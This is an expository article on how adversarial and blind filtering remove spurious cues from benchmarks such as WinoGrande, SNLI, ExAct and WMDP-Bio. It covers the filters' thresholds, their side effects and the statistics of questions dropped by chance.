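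It is debatable whether the pattern is spurious. People who find a thing exciting usually do like playing with it, and it takes some knowledge of climbing to see why a weak climber would stay on beginner walls. But a solver that matches positive with positive would get both pairs right without knowing anything about toys or climbing, so they are poor questions by the standard of the original Winograd challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues show that AFLite removed examples of the pattern, but they do not count how many of the deleted questions had it. The pattern may therefore explain a large or a small part of the fall from 2.53 to 0.12.

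### The first scores

The table gives the accuracy of people and models on the 1,767 test questions in 2019. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (majority vote of three workers) | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 79.1% |
| BERT, trained on WinoGrande | 64.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Rahman and Ng's pronoun questions | 58.9% |
| BERT, trained on Rahman and Ng's pronoun questions | 51.0% |
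| Several older language models combined | 50.9% |
| A program that searches the web for supporting text | 49.6% |
| BERT, given only the words near the blank | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, given only the words near the blank | 50.0% |

The human score of 94.0% is partly due to selection. Before filtering, the WinoGrande team dropped every question that at least two of three checkers got wrong, and the score is also based on a majority vote of three workers. Still, it shows that the questions AFLite kept are not mainly ones that people find confusing.

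RoBERTa scored much lower on WinoGrande than on the original Winograd schemas. After training on Rahman and Ng's questions, which include the lions and zebras example, it scored 83.1% on the original schemas and 58.9% on WinoGrande. BERT's score fell from 72.2% to 51.0%. Each model had the same training for both tests, so the difference must come from the test questions. The comparison does not show how much of that difference is due to missing cues. The crowd workers' sentences are also more varied and noisier than the experts', and a filter that deletes whatever RoBERTa's embeddings make predictable will leave a test that is hard for RoBERTa in any case.

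RoBERTa's accuracy rose with more training data, from 50.4% with 160 WinoGrande questions to 58.6% with 640, 67.6% with 2,558, 74.7% with 10,234 and 79.1% with the full set of about 40,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues extended this curve and estimated that models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. The training sets above include questions that AFLite had deleted. BERT and RoBERTa both stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions. RoBERTa evidently learned something from the deleted questions that also works on the filtered test, which could be common sense or a cue that survived the filtering.

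To look for surviving cues, the researchers trained and tested BERT and RoBERTa on only the end of each sentence, starting two words before the blank. For the trophy sentence, the input would include "because the _ is too large" and the two options, but not the fact that one object failed to fit into the other. RoBERTa scored 50.0% and BERT 51.9%. Simple associations between an option and the words near the blank therefore cannot explain RoBERTa's 79.1% on full sentences.

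The result is limited evidence of AFLite's effect because the researchers tested only filtered questions. Human checkers had already rejected questions that the words near the pronoun gave away, so the score might have been low before filtering too. The test also misses any cue that spans the whole sentence. A model given only the words saying that the monkey found "them" exciting cannot determine whether he loved the balls or the blocks, so it would fail even if every question followed the sentiment pattern.

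### Measuring the filter with its own embeddings

The divergence of 0.12 has a similar weakness. Sakaguchi and colleagues computed it from the same RoBERTa embeddings that AFLite had used to select examples for deletion. AFLite keeps deleting examples until linear classifiers can rarely predict the answers from those embeddings, so the two groups of answers would have moved closer together in those embeddings whether or not other cues remained. The figure also describes only one direction in the embeddings. It is good evidence that the algorithm worked as intended, but weak evidence that no cues remain for a model with different embeddings. Sakaguchi and colleagues cautiously concluded from it that the filtered set "should be challenging" for models that rely only on spurious correlations.

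Other researchers have since found cues that AFLite left behind. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) applies it to TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers arranged the test as pairs of true and false answers, trained 64 linear classifiers on embeddings from a network that they had not fine-tuned for the task, and removed the most predictable pairs in each round. When 476 pairs were left, a classifier that used only surface features of the answers could still tell true from false with an AUC of 0.603. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0.603 means that some usable cues remained. After a rival method had cut the dataset to the same size, the AUC was 0.528. The comparison favours the rival, because it was designed to remove the same six surface cues that the classifier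 uses.

The choice of embeddings also affects which models do poorly on the filtered questions. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with embeddings from 18 language models and found that scores fell especially far for models built on the same pretrained network that supplied the embeddings. RoBERTa supplied WinoGrande's embeddings and was also its best baseline. An equally capable model of another kind might therefore have scored higher than RoBERTa's 79.1% in 2019, partly because it could have used cues that AFLite could not detect from RoBERTa's embeddings.

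## Choosing the features and deciding how much to remove

Anyone running AFLite on a new dataset has to choose the embeddings, how many examples to delete in each pass, and when to stop. Le Bras and colleagues ran it on SNLI, MultiNLI, ImageNet, and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On SNLI they compared three kinds of embeddings. RoBERTa scored 79% on the most lenient filtered version of SNLI and 63% on the strictest.

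### Which embeddings to use

For the strictest version, Le Bras and colleagues took the embeddings from RoBERTa, as in WinoGrande, and set aside a random tenth of SNLI's training examples to fine-tune it. They made two more versions with weaker networks, one with BERT and the other with ESIM, an older inference model that starts from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

The table shows the accuracy of models that the researchers trained and tested on each version. The word-association classifier uses only how strongly each word is associated with each label. The bottom row gives human accuracy.

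| | Unfiltered | Random subset | GloVe-based filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Word-association classifier | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 41.5% | 41.9% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

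The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop in score. Cutting SNLI to 92,000 examples at random lowers the score by 4.3 points, while cutting it to the same size with the RoBERTa filter lowers it by 30. The adversary also doesn't have to be as strong as the model under test. The GloVe-based filter lowers RoBERTa's score by almost 14 points, although RoBERTa is far better than ESIM at the task.

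Stronger embeddings make the test harder, but they may not remove many more spurious cues. Switching from the GloVe-based filter to the RoBERTa filter lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on whole examples by another 16.3 points. It lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on hypotheses alone by only 5.1 points, and the word-association classifier does slightly better. So the GloVe-based filter had already removed most of the cues that either filter removes, at least among those these two tests can detect.

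The RoBERTa filter must also be deleting examples that are predictable for other reasons. Some may contain cues that span both sentences, such as the word overlap that HANS tests for, which a hypothesis-only model cannot detect. Le Bras and colleagues report more overlap among the examples that AFLite removed. Others may be predictable because RoBERTa's embedding already contains the result of a correct inference.

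Every version still has cues in the hypothesis. Even on the strictest version, RoBERTa scores 48.5% from hypotheses alone, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Part of that gap may come from a side effect of filtering. Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions, so a model that always answers "neutral" would probably beat 33%. They don't give the proportions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from cues that remain in the wording.

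On the other datasets, Le Bras and colleagues filtered with only the strongest embeddings available to them. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI. Its hypothesis-only accuracy on MultiNLI dropped from 60.3% to 44.4%, which removed more than half of its margin over guessing. On QNLI, where guessing scores 50%, its accuracy from the candidate sentence alone dropped only from 63.9% to 59.4%. It kept most of its margin over guessing there, even though its accuracy on the full input fell by 16 points.

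The researchers had no pretrained language model they could use for ImageNet, so they trained EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, from scratch on a fifth of the photographs and used it to filter the rest. They stopped when 40% of ImageNet was left. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, compared with 78.8% for a random 40% of the photographs.

Phang and colleagues found that stronger adversaries removed more examples from Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense. On SNLI and MultiNLI, they found no consistent relation between an adversary's strength and the number of examples removed, apart from the very weakest model. A builder who picks the strongest available network therefore has to run the filter to find out how much of the dataset will remain.

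### How many examples to delete in each pass

Le Bras and colleagues chose the number of deletions per pass and the number of classifiers based on the computing power they had. On SNLI, they trained 64 classifiers per pass, each on 50,000 examples, and then deleted up to 10,000 examples. At that rate, cutting the dataset from roughly 495,000 examples to 92,000 takes about 40 passes. For QNLI, a smaller dataset, they trained each classifier on 10,000 examples and deleted up to 2,000 per pass.

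The main evidence for using many passes is that RoBERTa scored 9.5 points higher on the version of SNLI left by the single-pass shortcut than on the equally large version left by AFLite. But the shortcut also used only one model, while AFLite uses 64 classifiers per pass. Le Bras and colleagues did not test these two differences separately, so the gap could come from the repeated scoring, from averaging over many classifiers, or from both.

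The size of each classifier's training set also matters because it determines how many examples are left to score. In WinoGrande's late passes, each question received only about 12 predictions. On SNLI, drawing 50,000 of the last 92,000 examples for training leaves 42,000 to score, so each example still receives about 64 × 42/92 ≈ 29 predictions. The SNLI classifiers also differ more from one another, because near the end any two share about 54% of their training examples, compared with 81% for WinoGrande. A builder who expects to keep a small dataset should therefore draw small training sets or train more classifiers per pass.

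### Where to stop

Le Bras and colleagues used both of AFLite's stopping rules on SNLI. They fixed the training set at 182,000 examples, because a model needs enough exposure to the task. They made a strict test with a threshold of 0.75, which left 92,000 examples. The best stopping point for a test may therefore not be the best one for training data.

A threshold of 0.75 is also easier to reach by luck on some datasets than on others. With WinoGrande's two possible answers and 12 predictions, a question without any cue would reach it about one time in 14. With three possible answers, as in SNLI, that would happen about one time in 260 with 12 predictions and almost never with 29. The filter therefore probably deleted few SNLI examples by luck.

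The threshold is lenient for SNLI. An example that the classifiers get right 70% of the time stays in the dataset, although guessing would be right only 33% of the time. AFLite can stop while many such examples remain, which is one reason cues survive. Lowering the threshold could remove these examples, but it would also delete more good ones.

The human scores show part of that drawback. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% with the RoBERTa filter, nearly doubling the error rate. Le Bras and colleagues calculated these figures from the five labels each validation example received when SNLI was built. The fall therefore reflects more disagreement among annotators about the examples that AFLite kept.

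Le Bras and colleagues' examples suggest that AFLite removed genuinely easy pairs as well as pairs that contain cues. One removed pair has the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat", which SNLI labels a contradiction. The label is doubtful, since a dog can catch a treat whether or not a cat does, but it is easy to predict because "cat" and "not" are both common in SNLI's contradictions. AFLite also removed a pair in which a man smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." This pair is valid but easy, since anyone who understands the premise can draw the inference.

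Some of the pairs that AFLite kept are hard because their labels are questionable. In one, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". SNLI labels the pair neutral, but many readers would call it an entailment. A classifier that has learned the ordinary meaning of the words will get such a pair wrong, so AFLite will keep it.

The SNLI figures also suggest that stricter filtering has diminishing returns. Compared with the unfiltered data, the GloVe-based filter lowers hypothesis-only accuracy by 18.4 points and human accuracy by 5.8. Replacing it with the RoBERTa filter lowers hypothesis-only accuracy by another 5.1 points and human accuracy by another 4.5. The RoBERTa filter may remove more cues than this comparison suggests, because the hypothesis-only test misses some. Still, a builder could track both numbers during filtering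 and use them to decide when to stop, instead of relying on a fixed threshold. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that future methods could consider whether human performance stays unchanged.

### Whether every predictive word is a spurious cue

A builder who deletes examples until nothing predicts the answer needs to know which predictive patterns are spurious. The most demanding answer comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. For a task with two equally likely labels, they require

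p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every word xᵢ,

which means that knowing that a word occurs should not help anyone guess the label y. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals a positive review, so a system for sorting reviews would benefit from using it. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, and works out the meaning from the whole text. They conclude that a test of understanding has to remove the correlation, because otherwise a model can pass by counting words.

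They also show why large datasets will almost always fail this condition. Suppose that a writer draws examples from an ideal source in which "amazing" is equally common in both kinds of review, but rejects a share r of the negative ones that contain it because they sound odd. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" becomes

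1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

If the writer rejects one in ten, r is 0.1 and the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. This difference is easier to detect when n, the number of reviews that contain the word, is larger. Gardner and colleagues use the z-statistic, which for two labels is z = 2√n × (share − 0.5). With 100 such reviews, z is about 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000, z is about 5.3, which exceeds even the strict threshold of about 5 that they use to correct for testing all 28,000 words in SNLI.

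A small habit that can't be detected in a small dataset becomes obvious in a large one, and collecting more data from the same writers doesn't remove it. This makes it harder to decide when to stop filtering, because deleting examples at random also makes cues harder to detect by leaving fewer examples. A builder who reports that a filter has reduced the number of detectable cues therefore has to compare the filtered dataset with a random subset of the same size.

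Gardner and colleagues made such a comparison on SNLI with a method other than AFLite. They used examples that another study had classified as "ambiguous" because a model's confidence in the right answer varied a lot during training. Far fewer words were significantly correlated with a label in these examples than in a random sample of equal size. Still, they find it unsatisfying to delete whole examples because of one word. For example, "nobody" occurs in 2,381 training examples, all but 13 of them contradictions, so balancing its labels by deletion would leave only about 20 examples.

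Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the condition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. The review stays positive if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but not if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy". Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as a criticism. Relying on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to cause errors on new data than relying on "amazing".

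Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show how rarely a dataset could satisfy the condition for every word. Even if sentences contain only a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective phrase, three balances have to hold. Positive and negative reviews must cover the same foods and use negation equally often, and negation must be common enough that "delicious" occurs as often in bad reviews as in good ones. The last balance would require people to write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". A richer grammar adds more conditions. He concludes that a correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious cue, and that only knowledge of the task can separate harmful correlations from the rest.

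### A word that is both cue and evidence

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call words such as "not" necessary but not sufficient. A reader needs to know whether "not" is present to determine the label, but that alone isn't enough. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing it doesn't change the label.

One word can be both a spurious cue and real evidence in the same dataset. In an invented set of 100 inference examples, for instance, the premise is always that a dog is asleep. Workers tend to contradict a premise by negating it, so the hypotheses are unevenly distributed.

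| Hypothesis | Correct label | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | entailment | 40 |
| The dog is not asleep | contradiction | 40 |
| The dog is awake | contradiction | 10 |
| The dog is not awake | entailment | 10 |

The word "not" is evidence in every example, because adding or removing it flips the label. It is also a spurious cue. Of the 50 hypotheses that contain it, 40 are contradictions, and a classifier that checks only for "not" scores 80% without comparing the hypothesis to the premise.

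Suppose a filter uses such classifiers, which always get the first two kinds of example right and the last two wrong. If the filter deletes a few of the predictable examples at a time and recomputes the scores, about 10 of each kind will be left when "not" stops predicting the label on its own, though the word still matters in every remaining example. If the filter instead deletes all 80 predictable examples in one pass, only "awake" and "not awake" remain. Every hypothesis with "not" is then an entailment, so the word predicts the opposite label from before, and does so more reliably.

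The choice of embeddings matters just as much. If the embeddings come from a network that handles negation correctly, a linear classifier may get all 100 examples right. The filter then does not distinguish between kinds of examples and keeps deleting until it reaches the minimum size, because it is detecting the reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

Joshi and colleagues used RoBERTa to test how irrelevant and necessary features differ. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", added to the end of some MultiNLI hypotheses, and their necessary feature was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", the model did about equally well on both groups. With word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted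 the label in its training data.

Their explanation is that the two groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, the model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week". With low overlap, it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels removes the cue but doesn't add examples of the knowledge missing from the training data.

### Balancing too little and too much

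Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any single word can mislead a model, and argue that any combination of words can too. They treat adversarial filtering as a form of balancing. As the adversary gets stronger, the filter removes subtler correlations, and in the limit only examples with no usable pattern are left.

They illustrate the problem with balancing too little using a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a model can still score perfectly by memorising the pairs. It may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" alone. To prevent this, a builder would have to balance pairs of words too, and then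 longer phrases.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found this problem in real datasets. They gave each training example a weight instead of deleting any, and chose the weights to make thousands of words less predictive at once. They measured the average distance between each label's share of the examples containing a given word and the share it should have. On SNLI, with 3,866 words, the distance fell from 0.057 to 0.040. On QNLI it fell from 0.042 to 0.012. But for a random sample of 200 pairs of adjacent words, the weights increased the distance from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI and from 0.134 to 0.173 on QNLI.

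On MultiNLI, where single words were hardly predictive to begin with, the method failed even for them, raising the distance from 0.022 to 0.084. Serrano and colleagues conclude that reducing bias in simple and complex features at the same time is probably not feasible. Their result applies less directly to AFLite, because its embeddings can represent combinations of words and its classifiers may therefore detect a predictive pair as easily as a predictive word. But it shows that a builder who checks only single words can make a dataset look cleaner while strengthening other cues.

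The argument against balancing too much uses the exclusive-or function, which takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone predicts the result, but the two together determine it. The four hypotheses about the dog have the same structure, with "not" as one bit and the choice between "asleep" and "awake" as the other. If a builder also balances pairs of bits, every input must occur equally often with the results 0 and 1, so no model can learn the function. The same happens in any dataset if the builder balances combinations up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all spurious cues while keeping enough to learn from.

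Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should look for it. People rarely state everything a listener needs, so understanding depends on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra, that people are happy to receive a gift, and that "the president of the United States" means the current one. Each assumption can fail, for instance in a story about a tiny elephant, so each would count as a spurious cue by the strictest definition. They think a model should know these defaults and use them when the context doesn't settle the matter. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they agree builders may want to balance away.

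In place of more balancing, they recommend these changes:

- **Richer contexts.** Builders could collect more examples of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that a model learns what "not amazing" means and has no need to forget what "amazing" means.
- **Permission to abstain.** A model that must always choose a label has nothing to lose by guessing from a cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave RoBERTa a sentence in which a film turned out, to the writer's "great surprise", different from what the writer had thought. It doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence.
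- **Little or no training on the task.** A model that sees only a few examples has less chance to learn the habits of a dataset's writers. Builders could then spend their effort on large test sets.

The last proposal addresses what models learn from a dataset, but it doesn't fix a flawed test. A model can learn cues from general text, as Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge, and it would find the association between lions and predators there.

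The best reply for defenders of balancing starts from Gardner and colleagues' distinction between a useful classifier and a test of understanding. Most of what Schwartz and Stanovsky fear losing is knowledge that a model would otherwise learn from training data, but a test doesn't have to teach that knowledge. A model can learn elsewhere that elephants are taller than zebras, and a test can then check whether it detects when a story contradicts this. Builders also don't have to balance every combination of words. AFLite has a threshold and a minimum dataset size so that it stops before that point, and Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some spurious cues and can improve generalisation.

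This reply is convincing for tests in which the text supplies the answer. It is weaker for tests of common sense, where the default assumption is often the answer. For example, the question about the trophy that is too large for the suitcase is about what usually happens. Twin sentences show that a builder can balance the shared words of such a question and keep its meaning, so the defenders are right that some balancing is harmless. But AFLite can also delete questions that a network answers from knowledge. The objection that balancing discards knowledge therefore applies more to a filter with strong embeddings than to balancing single words.

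### Restricting what the filter can use

If only knowledge of the task can separate cues from evidence, a benchmark builder can apply that knowledge by withholding the evidence from the filter. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, did this for tests about images and videos. Their method follows AFLite's loop of scoring, deleting and rescoring, but the scoring model never receives the image, so its correct predictions cannot depend on it.

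Brown and colleagues applied the filter to VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about the spatial layout of scenes in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". They judged the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. One model trained on similar questions scored 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without it, a gap of 12.4 points. The gap should widen if a filter removes mostly questions that don't require the video, but stay about the same if it just makes the test smaller, so they compared each filtered version with random deletion.

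| Method on VSI-Bench | Share deleted | Gap | Gap after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Automatic, within each type of question | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Hand-written rules for each type of question | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Deleting a fifth of the questions barely helped. The automatic filter beat random deletion only when it removed more than half of the questions and worked within each question type. Hand-written rules, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, did even better at the same rate of deletion. But they also changed what the test covers, removing 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues advise against treating the result as a replacement for the original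 test.

Even without the image, a model may answer correctly from general knowledge rather than from cues in the test. For example, it may answer a question about a refrigerator's height in a video by knowing how tall refrigerators usually are. Brown and colleagues therefore computed a second score, which subtracts the model's result before training on the other test questions from its result afterward. The difference measures what the model learned from the test's own patterns.

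They used this score on MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge with images, where training on the other questions had barely helped. They deleted the 100 highest-scoring questions out of 900. The gap for the model they tested rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but a thousand random deletions of the same size produced gaps between 4.6 and 8.8 points. A builder who gets such a result has no evidence that the filter is removing cues, so has no reason to delete more questions.

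## Removing questions that can be answered from the options alone

Many recent benchmarks use a partial-input test to filter items, often called blind filtering, usually without training any model. In a multiple-choice knowledge test, the builder hides the question and shows the model only the answer options. In a test about images or videos, the builder hides the image or video. If the model still picks the right answer, the builder deletes or rewrites the item.

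AFLite doesn't require the builder to choose what to hide, but it may delete a question because the network captured its meaning rather than a spurious cue. A blind filter that withholds the video from the model can't delete a question about the video for that reason, but the builder has to identify correctly which part of the input contains the cues.

Some of the questions that a blind filter finds contain no spurious cue. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, describes three kinds of question that models answer without the image. Some ask for general knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development. Some contain all the information needed to answer them, such as one asking how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30. Others ask about something with a likely answer, such as the colour of a toilet, which is usually white.

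The builder can delete the mosquito question without weakening a test of vision. But the toilet question is a fair question about a picture, and models answer it correctly without seeing the picture only because this toilet is the usual colour. If the builder deletes every such question, the remaining toilets will all be some other colour, so models can use that as a cue instead. The builder can also rewrite a question rather than deleting it, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, allows both.

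### Length limits and blind models in ExAct

*ExAct* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combined a blind filter with a rule against one known cue. The benchmark has 3,521 questions about videos of skilled activities such as basketball, cooking and playing the violin. For each question, the solver chooses among five comments on the performance. The correct comment comes from an expert, and GPT-4o wrote the four wrong ones by altering it.

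The known cue is length, so Yi and colleagues kept a question only if each wrong option was 80% to 120% as long as the right one and differed from it by no more than eight words.

The blind filter is meant to catch subtler patterns, which tend to appear when the wrong options are light edits of the correct one. Suppose the expert's comment is "keeps the elbow high and bends the knees", two wrong options change the elbow, and two change the knees. Three of the five options then have a high elbow, and three have bent knees. A model that combines the most common version of each detail can identify the expert's comment without the video.

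Yi and colleagues gave a set of language models only the five options and asked which comment best matched the video. They dropped the question if more than 20% of the models chose the right one. But 20% is also the average result of guessing, so this rule deletes many questions by luck. Suppose five models guess independently on a question without any cue. More than 20% of five means at least two, and the probability of that is

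1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 1 − 0.3277 − 0.4096 ≈ 0.263.

The filter would therefore drop about 26% of sound questions. Yi and colleagues do not state how many models they used, but using more would not solve the problem. With ten models guessing at random, the figure is 32%, and it approaches 50% as the number of models grows. Real models don't guess independently, since they may share a preference for, say, the first option. If they all made the same guess, the figure would be 20%.

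Losing sound questions at random makes a benchmark smaller but not otherwise worse. But if the same five guessers repeat their answers on the surviving questions, they score 11%, below the 20% expected from guessing, because the filter removed questions they happened to get right. A low score from the options alone is therefore evidence of a clean test only if it comes from models that weren't used for filtering.

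On the finished test, GPT-4o scored 44.7% with the video, compared with 61.9% for non-experts and 82.0% for experts. Yi and colleagues do not report how models score on it without the video, so the wording of the options could still account for some of the amount by which GPT-4o's score exceeds 20%.

### How many models have to be right

Other builders set the limit differently. *K9-Bench* (2026), a test about videos of dogs, took the majority vote of three language models on 9,608 questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) replaced each image with a white canvas and removed a question if any of the models to be tested got it right. The DatologyAI team ran 27 models without images on 33 existing datasets. For most open-ended questions, one correct answer was enough for removal, while for multiple-choice questions the limit was usually six.

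The table gives the probability that each rule drops a question without any cue, if the models guess independently.

| Rule for dropping a question | Options | Dropped by luck |
|---|---|---|
| All of three models right | 4 | 1.6% |
| At least two of three right, as in K9-Bench | 4 | 15.6% |
| At least two of five right (ExAct's rule with five models) | 5 | 26.3% |
| More than six of 27 right, as in DatBench | 4 | 53% |
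| At least one of three right | 4 | 57.8% |

A limit of six correct answers is slightly too low, because 27 guessers with four options average 6.75, although the DatologyAI team describes its multiple-choice limits as above the level of guessing. If the builder removed only questions with at least 12 correct answers, luck would remove only about 2% of sound questions. The real losses may be smaller than those in the table, because some models decline to answer without an image, as GPT-4o sometimes did in Brown and colleagues' tests.

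The strictest rule makes sense when an answer is hard to guess. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* first removed yes-or-no questions and questions that offered a choice with "or", so most of the remaining questions needed a specific fact. The rule makes less sense for a question about the colour of a toilet, since at least one of 27 models will almost certainly answer "white". The *DatBench* filter removed 54% of about 471,000 questions overall, ranging from 16% of those about diagrams and tables to 72% of general questions about photographs. These figures depend on the datasets, the limits and the number of models.

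A builder can also have a model judge a question instead of answering it. For *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for long conversations that include images, one judge model receives the text and the correct answer, and reports whether it could confidently have answered without the images. This method is less likely to reject a question because of a lucky guess, but the judge may miss a pattern that influences other models' answers if it would never mention that pattern in an explanation. The builders therefore overstate the check when they claim it "guarantees" that a strong text-only model cannot solve the benchmark.

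### The audit of WMDP-Bio

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered WMDP-Bio, an existing test, using the rule least affected by lucky guesses, which removes a question only if all three models answer it correctly from the options alone. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option biology questions, which serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers had trained language models on text with such material removed and wanted to measure how little the models knew, but a model that picks answers by their form would seem to know more than it does.

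Three other models, given only the answer options, scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, against 25% by chance. The best score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data ends before WMDP's release, so it had probably not memorised the answers. All three models were right on 405 questions, or 31.8%. If they had guessed independently at random, they would all have been right on about 1.6%, or 20 questions. At their actual accuracies, the figure would still be only 14% if their successes were unrelated. The models therefore tend to succeed on the same questions, as they would if something in those questions' options pointed to the answer.

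Option length is part of the explanation. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the test, even though subject experts developed it. A length rule like ExAct's would have limited this cue.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 flagged questions and kept the other 868. They then compared the two groups using their own models, this time with the questions visible.

| Biology text removed from training | Flagged questions | Remaining questions |
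|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Some (weaker filter) | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| More (stronger filter) | 49.1% | 34.7% |

They take the 30-point gap in the first row as confirmation that the original test contains many exploitable patterns. But some of that gap could come from easier questions, since a question that three models answer without reading it is probably easy for a fourth.

The other rows suggest that knowledge also helps on the flagged questions. The stronger filter, which removed biology text from the training data, halved the model's margin over chance on these questions, from 48 points to 24, and reduced it by a similar proportion on the rest, from 18 points to 10. The weaker filter removed about a third of the margin on the flagged questions and half on the rest. Filtering would hardly matter on the flagged questions if the models answered them from length alone. One flagged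 question asks what an enzyme does in influenza A. The right option is the longest, but it also mentions the virus's segmented RNA genome, so someone who knows virology might recognise influenza and choose it without seeing the question.

Removing the flagged questions therefore discards some evidence of real knowledge, which matters when the aim is to show that a model lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models without showing them the options together. They paired the question with one answer at a time and counted the answer with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice. This worked for 1,076 questions, excluding only those that require comparing options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer. The models trained on filtered text scored at about chance on this version.

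### Training a classifier on the test set

A model that has never seen a test's answers may score poorly even when the text contains patterns it could easily learn. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which introduces a test of memory for first-person video, gave one 8-billion-parameter model only the text of 1,017 four-option questions. The model scored 23.8%, slightly below chance, and the paper concluded that the text gives away very little.

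The results of Brown and colleagues show why this conclusion is premature. They trained a classifier on the test set itself:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without the images or videos.
3. Use it to answer the fifth part. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it is how close the answer comes.
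4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once.

Every question therefore gets a score from a model that did not train on it. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench, which tests spatial layout in videos. The table compares the average scores with those of the same model before training.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 |
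| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Before training, the model did about equally badly on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training raised its score by 5 points on MMStar and 14 on VSI-Bench. MMStar's builders had already used a blind filter and then reviewed the questions by hand. The largest gains were on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of 42.

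MMMU shows the opposite pattern. Training did not help, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. An ordinary blind filter using GPT-4o would still flag about half of the multiple-choice questions.

Models can learn a test's patterns without seeing its answers if their training data comes from the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions based on VSI-Bench's templates but about other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

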